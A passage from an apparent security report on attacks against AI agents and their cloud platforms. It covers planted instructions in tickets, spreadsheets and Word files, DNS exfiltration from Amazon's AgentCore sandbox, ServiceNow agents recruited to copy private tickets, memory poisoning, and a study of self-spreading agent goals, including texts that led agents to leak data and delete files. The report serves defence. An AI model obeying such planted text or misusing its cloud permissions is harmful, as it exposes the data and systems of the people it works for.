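The testers talked to the assistant directly, so this was direct prompt injection. The test shows what such an assistant can do after a successful injection, but not that an injection planted in an issue or document would have succeeded, or that an outsider could have reached the assistant. The company's network rules allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain, and they did not distinguish the company's GitHub account from the testers'.

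A company could close this gap by limiting the assistant to named repositories and making it refuse any token that appears in a conversation. The assistant has its own credentials for its normal work, so it should rarely need someone else's. Criminals also have reasons to exploit this gap. Mandiant also investigated supply-chain attacks in March by UNC6780, a group that stole AI service credentials and private AI data.

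### Repairing the pipeline

Rizwan compares letting a model use a shell while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user a shell. The comparison is useful for deciding what a triage job may do. Cline removed its AI triage workflows and says that any replacement will be read-only, with no shell. An agent could still read an issue and suggest a label, and ordinary software could check that the label is on a fixed list before applying it. The most a planted title could then cause is a wrong label. However, the agent would no longer be able to investigate the problem or draft a reply, which was part of what Cline wanted from it.

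An agent without shell access may still be able to leak secrets stored on its machine if it can read files and post comments. Guan recommends listing the few tools, secrets and network destinations that an agent needs and blocking everything else. If only certain dangerous commands are banned, an attacker can use others that aren't on the list. The agent's model key has to stay because the agent can't run without it, but a low spending limit would reduce the loss if the key were stolen.

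Jobs that publish software should also not use a cache that less trusted jobs can write to. Cline has removed the cache from all workflows that handle publishing credentials. Khan notes that this adds only a few minutes to a release. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was safe because it had its own repository and credentials, which the triage job's cache could not reach. Khan also advises publishing nightly versions under a separate name and publisher account, so that a stolen nightly token can't be used to publish a regular release.

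Cline's npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived stored token that an attacker could steal and use a week later. When a release job runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the job's project and workflow, and npm accepts this as temporary permission to publish. npm also receives a record, called a provenance attestation, that links the package to the code and job that produced it.

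This method works only if the maintainers turn off the old one. Likhith says that Cline's earlier releases had already used the new method, whereas Rizwan lists it among the changes made after the incident. Either way, npm still accepted the old token on 17 February. Endor Labs advises maintainers to also disable publishing with such tokens. Temporary permission also doesn't protect a release job that is running an attacker's code, because the code could presumably publish during the job. The package would then carry a genuine attestation. Removing the shared cache is therefore still necessary.

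Provenance records made the Cline release easier to spot. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after it appeared, because someone had published it from a user account without the usual provenance attestation. Companies that install other people's packages can also wait before accepting new versions. StepSecurity's product waits two days by default, which would have kept out the Cline release, since it was available for only eight hours. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through early.

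## From an agent's sandbox to the cloud account: Amazon and Google agent platforms

Companies can rent infrastructure for their agents instead of running their own. Amazon sells a set of hosting services called Bedrock AgentCore, and Google sells similar ones under the names Vertex AI and Dialogflow. The provider runs the agent in a sandbox on its own machines, which should limit the damage if an attacker takes over the agent. But the company also has to give the sandbox permissions in its cloud account, because the agent couldn't do much work without them. No planted command ever ran in the LogJack experiment, but researchers did run code on these platforms and found out what an attacker could do with the permissions.

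### How code in a sandbox gets cloud permissions

Suppose the imaginary company moves its support agent to AgentCore. A customer attaches a spreadsheet of failed exports to a ticket, and an engineer asks the agent to look for a pattern. Language models are unreliable at calculating over thousands of rows, so the agent writes a short Python program and sends it to AgentCore's code interpreter, a separate service.

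1. When the company set up the interpreter, it attached a cloud role.
2. Amazon starts a small virtual machine for this session, separate from those of other customers.
3. The agent's program needs an older export from S3, Amazon's storage service. It asks the metadata service, a small web service that only software on that machine can reach, for credentials.
4. The metadata service returns temporary keys for the role.
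5. The program uses the keys to request the file. S3 checks what the role may do and sends it.

This arrangement means programmers don't have to store permanent keys in their code, where they might leak. But the metadata service doesn't distinguish between legitimate and malicious programs. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a guide for security analysts, warns that all code inside such a sandbox takes on the role's identity. If an attacker's sentence in the customer's spreadsheet changes the program that the agent writes, the attacker's code gets the same keys. It can use them immediately or, if data can leave the sandbox, send them to the attacker.

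### What one broad role opens up

Amazon's starter toolkit, a command-line program for setting up a first agent, can create the role automatically. Two research teams found that this default role had very broad permissions. The first three rows below come from BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) and the rest from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

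| What the default role allowed | What an attacker's code could do with it | What a narrow role would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read all S3 storage in the account | Copy customer files and backups | Read one folder |
| Use every table in DynamoDB, a database service | Read and change application records | Read the tables the task needs |
| Read every stored secret | Log in to other databases and outside services | No secrets |
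| Use every agent's memory | Read other users' conversations or plant text in them | Use its own memory |
| Run code in every interpreter | Borrow the role of a more powerful interpreter | Use its own interpreter |
| Download every container image | Read the source code of unrelated software | Download its own image |

The toolkit creates this role for the agent, and a code interpreter has its own role. But BeyondTrust found public example projects that also gave the toolkit's role to a code interpreter. AgentCore doesn't prevent this, because a role meant for one of its services also works with the others. A gateway, which connects agents to tools, may well need to read a stored password, but an interpreter doesn't need that permission to add up columns.

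Unit 42 showed how these permissions combine. Its researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent, without specifying how. Using that agent's role, they downloaded a second agent's container image and found the identifier of the second agent's memory in a file. The role already permitted access to every memory, so they had lacked only the identifier. They inferred from the permissions that an attacker could then read or alter the second agent's conversations.

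Amazon's security team replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. However, developers often keep the settings that made their first version work. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced the attack in June and reported that the toolkit still came with the broad role.

### The lookup path out of Amazon's sandbox

AgentCore's code interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives it full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls. Amazon described the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". Customers who believe this may attach a role with more permissions than they otherwise would, since stolen data could not leave the sandbox, and Unit 42 says they often do.

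In September 2025, BeyondTrust's researchers discovered that the sandbox still let programs look up the addresses of outside websites. To connect to a site, a program first has to turn the site's name into a numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a server called a resolver, which, if it doesn't know the answer, queries other servers until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see names that software looks up under it and choose the answers. A program in the sandbox can send out small pieces of data in the names and receive instructions in the answers, without making an ordinary connection. Unit 42 reported the same path to Amazon that November.

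In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the researchers put instructions in a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet. An agent that reads the file as part of its prompt writes a program that includes the code the instructions ask for, and the program starts checking for commands from the attacker. The researchers used this channel to send commands to the sandbox from outside. The role let them list the storage in their test account and copy out files of invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures.

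The step from the spreadsheet to the program is the least documented. BeyondTrust names no model and gives no success rate, and it notes that the application has to let a user's input influence the code. The later steps are much better supported, because Amazon reproduced both the lookups and the remote control. Unit 42's researchers started from code already running in the interpreter, so their work confirms that such code can reach outside it, but not that planted text can get the code running there. An attacker could also run code in the interpreter without planted text, by tampering with one of the more than 270 third-party software packages that came with it.

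### "Operating as expected"

Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November 2025 but had withdrawn it by 17 November "due to other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead, and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. When BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, Amazon said that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach S3.

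That explains why the sandbox had to look up Amazon's own names, but not why it could look up any domain. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the original promise of complete isolation, the severity score of 7.5 out of 10 Amazon gave the flaw, and the fix it tried in November. On 15 April 2026, a month after publication, Amazon closed the path after all.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three modes eleven days later. In sandbox mode, outside domain names no longer resolved and the only connection that opened was to S3. An attacker can rent S3 storage too, so code in the sandbox could copy data there if its role allowed writing to other people's storage. Gebala thought this was possible but did not try it.

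VPC mode, which Amazon recommends for complete isolation, did worse on this point. Gebala's private network had no internet connection, yet programs inside it could still look up external domain names. By default, Amazon gives every private network a DNS resolver, which itself forwards queries outside the network. The lookups stopped once Gebala added Amazon's DNS firewall and allowed only Amazon's domains. Amazon had told Unit 42 that customers could use this firewall against such leaks, but customers who only turned on VPC mode would have remained exposed. Gebala tested alone, in one region, and did not send any data out, but the test cost eight cents, so others can easily check the result.

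### Keys for anyone who asks

Unit 42 found a separate weakness in AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts an agent's own logic. Its metadata service returned the role's keys in response to a simple web request. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a common flaw that lets an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. If the agent's software had this flaw, an outsider could make it fetch the metadata address and pass back the keys, without running any code.

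A newer version of the metadata service requires a session token, which a program must obtain with a different kind of request. An attacker can't send that request through a typical SSRF flaw. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents use only the newer version, and Amazon lets customers switch off the old one on existing agents. The token doesn't stop an attacker whose code is already running in the sandbox, because that code can request a token too.

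*Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (Parizer and Peleg, 2026), a conference talk by two Varonis researchers, describes an attack that starts with an SSRF flaw in an MCP server hosted on AgentCore. Because the server's role had overly broad permissions, the flaw led to a takeover of the cloud account. Planted text might achieve something similar through an agent whose tool fetches any address it is given, but neither team reports testing that.

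### Google's default identities

Google's hosting service for agents, Vertex AI Agent Engine, also used to give agents an identity that developers might never think about. For Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. The agent ran in their own project (Google's term for a group of cloud resources). By default, it ran as a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can work inside the customer's project. With the stolen credentials, the researchers could read all the data in the project's storage.

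The attack began with a malicious agent package, not a planted email or ticket. The researchers deployed the package themselves, but Unit 42 points out that developers share ready-made agents online, so a company could install a malicious one unwittingly.

The same credentials gave access to private stores of Google's own software. Google assured Unit 42 that the account could not alter the production copies, which would rule out using it to infect other customers. The scope of the machine's access token also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account also needed permission to use a company's data in those services, and it had none. Google responded by documenting how the platform uses these accounts and advising customers to supply their own service account. Its documentation now recommends a separate identity for each agent, according to VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default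 permissions exposed a path*.

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same service agent starting from an existing cloud permission. Anyone allowed to update a deployed agent could add code to one of its tools and collect the service agent's credentials once somebody used that tool. The credentials gave access to the project's storage and to its agents' chats and memories.

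Their second route involved Ray, software that spreads heavy computing over many machines. A user with Google's read-only "Viewer" role for Vertex AI could open a command line with full control of a Ray cluster's main machine. The user could then take credentials that gave read and write access to data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

Google told XM Cyber that both routes were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. This defence has some merit for the first route, because updating an agent means changing its code, and a company should expect that code to run with the agent's permissions. It is a poor defence of the second, because an administrator who makes somebody a Viewer doesn't expect that person to be able to change the company's data.

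### One edit permission in Dialogflow

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for customer-service chatbots. Developers can add short pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to a conversation, for instance to check an order number. In July 2026, Varonis' *Rogue Agent* revealed that the Code Blocks of all agents in the same project ran in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers couldn't inspect.

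An attacker needed permission to edit only one agent, which by design let them run Python. The flaw was that this Python could replace the program that ran everyone's Code Blocks. The replacement could then read the conversations of every agent in the project that used Code Blocks and send messages as those agents, for example asking users to re-enter their passwords. The attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards, and the cloud customer's logs would not show the replacement.

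The environment also had open internet access, even for companies that had set up Google's network perimeter to keep data in. Its metadata service gave out keys too, but they belonged to a Google-owned account with few permissions, so they were far less useful to an attacker than those in Vertex AI. Google began fixing the problem in April 2026 and finished in June. Varonis knew of no attacks that had used it.

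The Hacker News (2026) contrasts Rogue Agent with attacks that fool a model, because Rogue Agent never touched the model. It started from an existing cloud permission, which an attacker might get by stealing a developer's account. Dialogflow had related problems before. Tenable (2025) found that someone who could edit an agent's tools could use the broad permissions of Dialogflow's service agent to call other cloud programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes a similar flaw, which let someone with permission to edit an agent's outside connections gain permissions over the project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025.

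### XM Cyber's eight routes through Bedrock

Bedrock is Amazon's wider platform for building AI applications. In March 2026, Shparaga described eight ways to attack it in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026).

| Target | What the attacker must already be able to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records of model use | Read the log storage, redirect the logs or delete them | Reads prompts or removes evidence |
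| Sources of a knowledge base | Read the source files or a stored secret | Gets documents, or logins to services such as SharePoint |
| Index of a knowledge base | Get the index's stored credentials | Controls what agents can search |
| An agent | Create or change agents | Gives the agent new instructions or harmful tools |
| A function the agent calls | Change the function's code | Runs code during tool calls |
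| A flow (a fixed sequence of steps) | Change the flow | Copies data out or skips an approval check |
| Guardrails, Amazon's filters | Change or delete them | Weakens protection against injection |
| Shared prompts | Change them | Alters every agent that uses them |

Every route requires a permission or credential in advance, so none begins with retrieved text. Shparaga calls the starting permissions low-level, but that understates several of them. For example, someone who can replace a function's code can already run programs in the company's account. The list is more useful as a guide to which permissions a company should never give an agent.

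An attacker who begins with planted text could still take some of these routes later. The spreadsheet in BeyondTrust's demonstration caused code to run in a sandbox with the role's permissions. The toolkit's default role could read all storage and every stored secret, which was probably enough to read the logs and steal a knowledge base's login. None of these teams demonstrated the complete sequence. Of the findings on these platforms, only BeyondTrust's was shown to start from text an agent reads. The others show what an attacker could do after getting in some other way.

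### Narrowing the role and closing the exits

The most valuable fix is to give each agent and each interpreter its own narrow role, because this helps wherever the attacker starts. An interpreter that only analyses files the agent gives it needs no role. If a program has to fetch its own data, its role can be limited to reading one folder, which would also block the route out through S3 that Gebala describes. Somebody has to work out what each agent needs and update its role when its job changes, which is work the default roles were meant to save.

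Parizer and Peleg advise separating the permissions for deploying an agent from those for running it. A deployment tool has to create resources and attach roles to them. If an agent could do the same, an attacker who controlled it could create a new sandbox with a more powerful role and run code there. Elastic tells analysts to look for this method in its guide.

On Google's platform, a company should replace the default service agent with its own service account or a separate identity for each agent. It should also treat permission to edit an agent as permission to run code, and review who has that permission. Customers could not have fixed Dialogflow's shared environment themselves, but putting sensitive chatbots in a separate project would have limited the damage, because the environment was shared only within a project.

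Requiring session tokens for metadata requests is worthwhile and takes little effort, but it stops only attackers who can't run code. Varonis argues that an environment for running code should have no access to a metadata service. A program that needs cloud data would then have to get it through another service that holds the credentials. Action gateways take this approach further.

Gebala recommends a private network with a DNS firewall that permits only listed domain names, or Amazon's repaired sandbox mode for simpler jobs. Neither would prevent an attacker's code from deleting records that the role allows it to delete.

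## From a weak agent to a powerful one: ServiceNow

A company can limit what an agent does and still be exposed if that agent can call on a more powerful one. ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that companies use to run IT support, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on the tickets. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack in which an agent that could only read and summarise tickets called on a second agent that could change them. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research at the time, carried out the attack with agents and accounts he had set up himself.

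### Two tickets and two agents

Costello used two of the agents that come with the product and put them on a chat channel open only to an administrator. The first categorises incident tickets. The second manages records, and can read, create and update tickets and similar items. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user files ticket 2. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy the description of ticket 1 into ticket 2 before doing anything else, and to look for other agents if it can't do this itself.
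2. The administrator has the categorising agent work on ticket 2.
3. The categorising agent has no tool for updating tickets, so the platform finds the record agent and passes the task to it.
4. The record agent reads ticket 1 and writes its contents into ticket 2.
5. The ordinary user opens ticket 2 and reads them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, more complex texts got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role or to email data out of the company. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly and gives no success rates, so the copied ticket is the best-documented result.

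By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the conversation. This is usually sensible, and much safer than the exempt database account in the Supabase case, because an employee's agent can do no more than the employee. But the administrator was allowed to read ticket 1, so both agents were too. The categorising agent was weak only because it lacked a tool that the record agent had.

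### The settings behind the attack

Three settings let the agents find each other, and all three were on by default. The language model has to support agent discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents have to be on the same team, and the platform puts all agents on the same chat channel in the same team. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which happens when somebody publishes it. The Orchestrator, a background component that most administrators don't know exists, according to Costello, then picks the most suitable agent on the team for a task.

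The attack also needed tools that run without a person's approval. AppOmni describes this as a choice made for each tool rather than a general default. A system-wide setting, off by default, can make all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if one of them does.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello doesn't dispute this. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that the discovery is alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of default options. ServiceNow has a point, since the software did what its settings specified and customers can change them. But an administrator who publishes a ticket summariser is unlikely to expect it to gain the abilities of every other agent on the channel.

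AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. In that mode, the administrator could have noticed that a request to categorise one ticket had led to another. But people tire of approving actions, as Supabase warned about its own product.

AppOmni also recommends splitting agents into teams that each have only the abilities needed for one task. This would have separated the categorising agent from the record agent, though companies would lose some of the cooperation that discovery is meant to provide. An administrator who asked the record agent directly about ticket 2 might still have got the same result, because that agent can read tickets itself.

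The last recommendation is to monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original task. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for this on 19 November, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Another security vendor, Adversa AI, lists "role masking" among ServiceNow's controls in its undated rating, *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks*. Role masking presumably limits which of the user's rights an agent takes on, which would address the problem more directly than monitoring.

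Costello found a separate ServiceNow flaw, BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), that needed no planted text. According to AppOmni, an attacker could get past the login checks and run agents as any user because the software used the same built-in secret everywhere and accepted an email address as proof of identity.

### Why each agent looks safe on its own

A security reviewer who checked Costello's two agents separately could reasonably approve both, because the danger comes from the connection between them. The categorising agent reads text from people the company may not trust, but it can't change anything. The record agent can change a great deal, but its requests come from an administrator or another agent on its team.

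The record agent receives an ordinary request from another agent on its team, and the request may not show that it originated in ticket 2. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a confused deputy failure, and says language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that resisted an injection complied when another agent made the same request. Testing the record agent with malicious tickets would therefore not show how it responds to requests from other agents.

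*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a household lock to demonstrate the problem. A malicious search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the other agents to open the front door, and the lock agent did. The researchers found that planted text could cause the same kind of failure without a malicious agent.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a larger test on a live internal platform, where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, that asked for its owner's private wallet data and told it to forward the instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits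 on how many actions they could take. The source of such a message is hard to trace because an agent in the middle of the chain sees only the agent that contacted it.

Checks between agents can help a lot. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. An attacker who can keep filing tickets might still get through eventually.

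### Keeping track of who wrote the text

A rule that accounts for the ticket's author could have stopped the record agent's action. *Conflux* (2026) defines an action as privilege escalation if anyone who influenced it lacks the right to perform it. To apply this definition, the software has to label text with its origin and keep that label as the text moves between agents. The table shows the ServiceNow attack without the label and then with it.

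| Step | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator asks for ticket 2 to be categorised | The task belongs to the administrator | Influenced by the administrator |
| The categorising agent reads ticket 2 | The description joins the context window as plain text | Influenced by the administrator and the ticket's author |
| The categorising agent asks for ticket 1 to be copied | The record agent sees a teammate's request | The request carries both names |
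| The record agent tries to read ticket 1 | The platform checks the administrator's rights and allows it | The platform checks both people's rights and refuses, because the author may not read ticket 1 |

The surrounding software, rather than the agents, has to write these labels. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats any agent that has read a tool's output, a memory or a message as potentially hostile, since an attacker may already be steering it. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes attaching the verified source to each incoming message, keeping it attached in the agent's context and memory, and checking it before any protected operation. Verifying only the sender would achieve little here, because the request really did come from the categorising agent.

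This is a use of information-flow control. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input shaped its output, so *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) assumes that the output must carry every label on the input. An agent that had read fifty tickets in one session could then act only where all fifty authors had permission. Starting each ticket with an empty context window would avoid this, but the agent could no longer compare tickets.

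The rule can also block useful work. The ticket's author influences which category the agent chooses but may have no right to set categories, so the company would have to grant that right explicitly for the agent to do its job. *Conflux* allows for such recorded grants, but its working system doesn't yet cover delegation. The right-hand column of the table therefore goes further than the paper's results.

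### Memory and stored documents

Planted text saved in an agent's memory can lose its label of origin between sessions, just as it did between the two agents. If an agent saves a note about a stranger's email, it may treat that note as the company's own knowledge in a later session started by a different employee.

The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* summarises an attack of this kind from July 2026, called MemGhost. A single email could get a personal assistant to save a false fact about its user and hide the change. The false fact then influenced answers in later sessions.

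That same month Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word file could make Microsoft 365 Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. Using the new file in a second drafting session had the same effect. A rule against documents from outside the company wouldn't block the new file, because Copilot produced it inside the company. Microsoft first blocked his original wording and then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says that reworded instructions worked on GPT-5.6 the next day. The attack requires someone to use the infected document for drafting or editing, and he demonstrated altered reports, not access to other systems.

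Some companies already write to assistants' memories for marketing. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft identified 31 companies in February 2026 whose websites used prepared links, such as "Ask AI" buttons, to make a visitor's assistant favour them. The links can contain an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is far from an attack on infrastructure, but it exploits the same weakness.

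A specialist quoted by IT Pro recommends recording where and when each memory originated, and letting unverified memories expire. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also recommends version history and rollback, like those in databases. It notes that tamper-proofing reveals whether an entry has changed, not whether it was harmful from the start. Once an agent has shared a bad memory with other agents, deleting the original isn't enough. NeuroTaint, a tool described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), is meant to trace an action back to the outside text behind it, including text from earlier sessions. It works after the fact, so it could help a company clean up the damage but not prevent it.

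### A one-paragraph warning

If planted text can pass from agent to agent and from session to session, it might keep spreading on its own. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this and a simple defence in *Mind Viruses*, a study with researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL.

In the first set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them a system prompt that promoted a cause, with instructions to win over the others by direct message. A text promoting the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread more easily. In one of 20 trials with the AI-dominance text, the Gemini agents contacted the cloud metadata service, which supplies temporary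 keys on the Amazon and Google platforms, but did no damage.

The second set-up was a chain of agents that met in pairs. The software wiped the conversation after each meeting, so the text could survive only in files. As in OpenClaw, one of these files, SOUL.md, is included in the agent's system prompt, and the agent can edit it. Agents that had saved the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. Planted text is therefore much more likely to reappear in later conversations if an agent can edit its own system prompt.

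The texts in the chain made agents take specific actions, such as deleting a user's files or installing software from an unknown source. An AI model had rewritten most of the texts over many rounds to make them spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the target agents' system prompts to warn them that some agents had picked up goals that spread themselves, and to tell them to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. Spread fell to almost nothing. Some of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its files.

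To see whether an attacker could get around the warning, the researchers ran 15 more rounds of rewriting against it and tested over 150 texts. The model doing the rewriting could read the failed conversations. No text got further than one agent. The warning probably works so well because the texts had to include an explicit request to pass them on, and the warning describes that request.

This adaptive test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers didn't try established jailbreaks, which might get an agent to ignore the warning. The agents in the chain also had little else to do, and the researchers put the text directly into the first agent's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an email or ticket could start the spread. A search of archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, found several attempts but no clear case of a text spreading from agent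 to agent.

The warning may also make agents less cooperative. One warned agent refused a message, though it conceded that the message might have been a genuine system test. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which defences against spread could hinder cooperation between agents.

For a company using ServiceNow, the larger limitation is that the warning targets repeated spread. In rare cases, a warned agent carried out the harmful action and refused only to pass it on. Costello's ticket needed one agent to ask another for help just once, and the experiment didn't test the warning against such a request. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present threat limited, partly because an attacker who controls one agent can often reach the whole machine without spreading to others. They expect this to change as companies give specialised agents separate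 permissions, since an attacker may then have to go through several agents to reach the one with the right access.

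## What attackers have been seen doing

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far, usually in their own test accounts. The 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed were also mostly demonstrations. The main exception is Cline, where an outsider published a bad release with a token they had probably stolen through instructions planted in an issue title. To find out what criminals do, security companies have put decoy servers on the internet, searched web pages and software for planted instructions, and investigated break-ins.

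### Decoy servers

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on honeypots, decoy servers that the cloud-security company left exposed for 90 days to record what attackers did to them. The honeypots included LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from several providers, and tools for building agents, such as Flowise and LangChain. A gateway is an attractive target because it can hold the keys for every provider it uses.

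Much of what Wiz recorded was ordinary exploitation of exposed servers. LiteLLM can connect agents to MCP servers, and a flaw in its login check let in anyone who sent a token, even a single letter. Another flaw was in a feature for testing an MCP server before saving its settings. The software ran whatever start-up command the settings contained, without a model having to read or obey anything. Attackers submitted a command that installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The fake server then replied correctly, so the test appeared to succeed. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with another one.

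Wiz also reports what it calls "blind prompt injection", in which attackers sent requests meant to make an agent run a shell command that looked up a web address unique to that target. The attackers couldn't see the agent's answer, but their server recorded the lookup, so they knew the command had run. In the successful sessions, they then installed a cryptominer.

Of the activity the honeypots recorded, this was the closest to an attack through planted text, but the evidence is weaker than the name suggests. Wiz reconstructed a likely prompt from published injection techniques and from the record of which programs had started which others, without having captured the real prompts. That record alone doesn't rule out an ordinary flaw in the agent software. Even if Wiz is right, the attackers sent their instructions straight to the agent, which is direct prompt injection, not planted text.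 Wiz gives no count of the attacks, and it sells products that detect them.

Another team ran a decoy MCP server with no login. According to a summary on the threat-information site OffSeq, about 1,000 sources reached it between May and July 2026, and 24 of them exploited it. They ran 628 shell commands and searched its store of secrets 248 times. Somebody then used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the account owner's expense. This shows real attackers carrying out the later part of the chain, from an agent's tools to a cloud account. They didn't need to fool an agent first, because the server let anyone use the tools.

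GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server, and outsiders found every one within days. A newsletter article, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, reports that two internet addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints in 80,469 sessions over eleven days from 28 December 2025, apparently looking for badly configured gateways. But a decoy server has no staff or customers, so we can learn little from it about an attacker who sends a ticket to one particular company.

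### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, but mostly found articles about prompt injection. They then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious text belonged to the page around it, and people checked the results.

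Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, while others wanted AI summaries to favour their business or AI agents to stay away. One page was designed to send agents to a second page that never finished loading. A few texts were meant to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

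Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious texts between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could represent very few pages. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had reported only planted text, not any case of a page hijacking an agent.

Unit 42 found a more determined attempt in December 2025. A page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. The page's creators hid the text in several ways, including tiny type, transparent type, encoded text and a script that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. If a filter removed one copy, another might still get through. The page was clearly a commercial scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on an ad checker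 in real use.

In March 2026 Unit 42 described this page along with twelve other cases, and counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. Across all its detections, 28.6% were attempts to make a model produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were attempts to destroy data. Unit 42 rated severity by the action requested in the text, since it had little information about which texts worked. One of its "critical" cases is a single hidden line telling the reader to delete its database. That line could do harm only if an agent had write access to a database and readily obeyed the instruction.

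Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found and published in April. Two were written to obtain money, one by having the agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Two were written to stop an AI system from answering, and two to promote a website or its author. The rest were written to obtain an API key, delete what looks like a backup folder, direct agents to a site's administration page, or control the output in some other way. The PayPal page is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two counts would count it twice.

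Sewani concludes that a "real-world action executes" in every case, but he describes no agent that carried one out. Some of the pages also look less criminal than he suggests. One asked for a poem about corn. The page that asked for an API key also told AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so its author may have been protecting a puzzle.

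*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied injections from real web pages and found that models complied in at most 8% of cases. The rate was highest among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can reach many agents. The low rate also reflects the poor quality of most of the texts. Ye and colleagues had far more success with texts that imitated a trusted source.

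### UNC6780 and the coding assistants

The best evidence that criminals with real victims use prompt injection comes from break-ins that Mandiant investigated in March 2026. The attackers were UNC6780, also called TeamPCP, the financially motivated group mentioned earlier for stealing AI service credentials. According to Help Net Security, the group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models. These scanners read a package's code to decide whether it is malicious, so text inside the package is retrieved content. The group presumably wanted the scanners to pass its malware as safe. Help Net Security doesn't report what the planted texts said or whether any of them worked.

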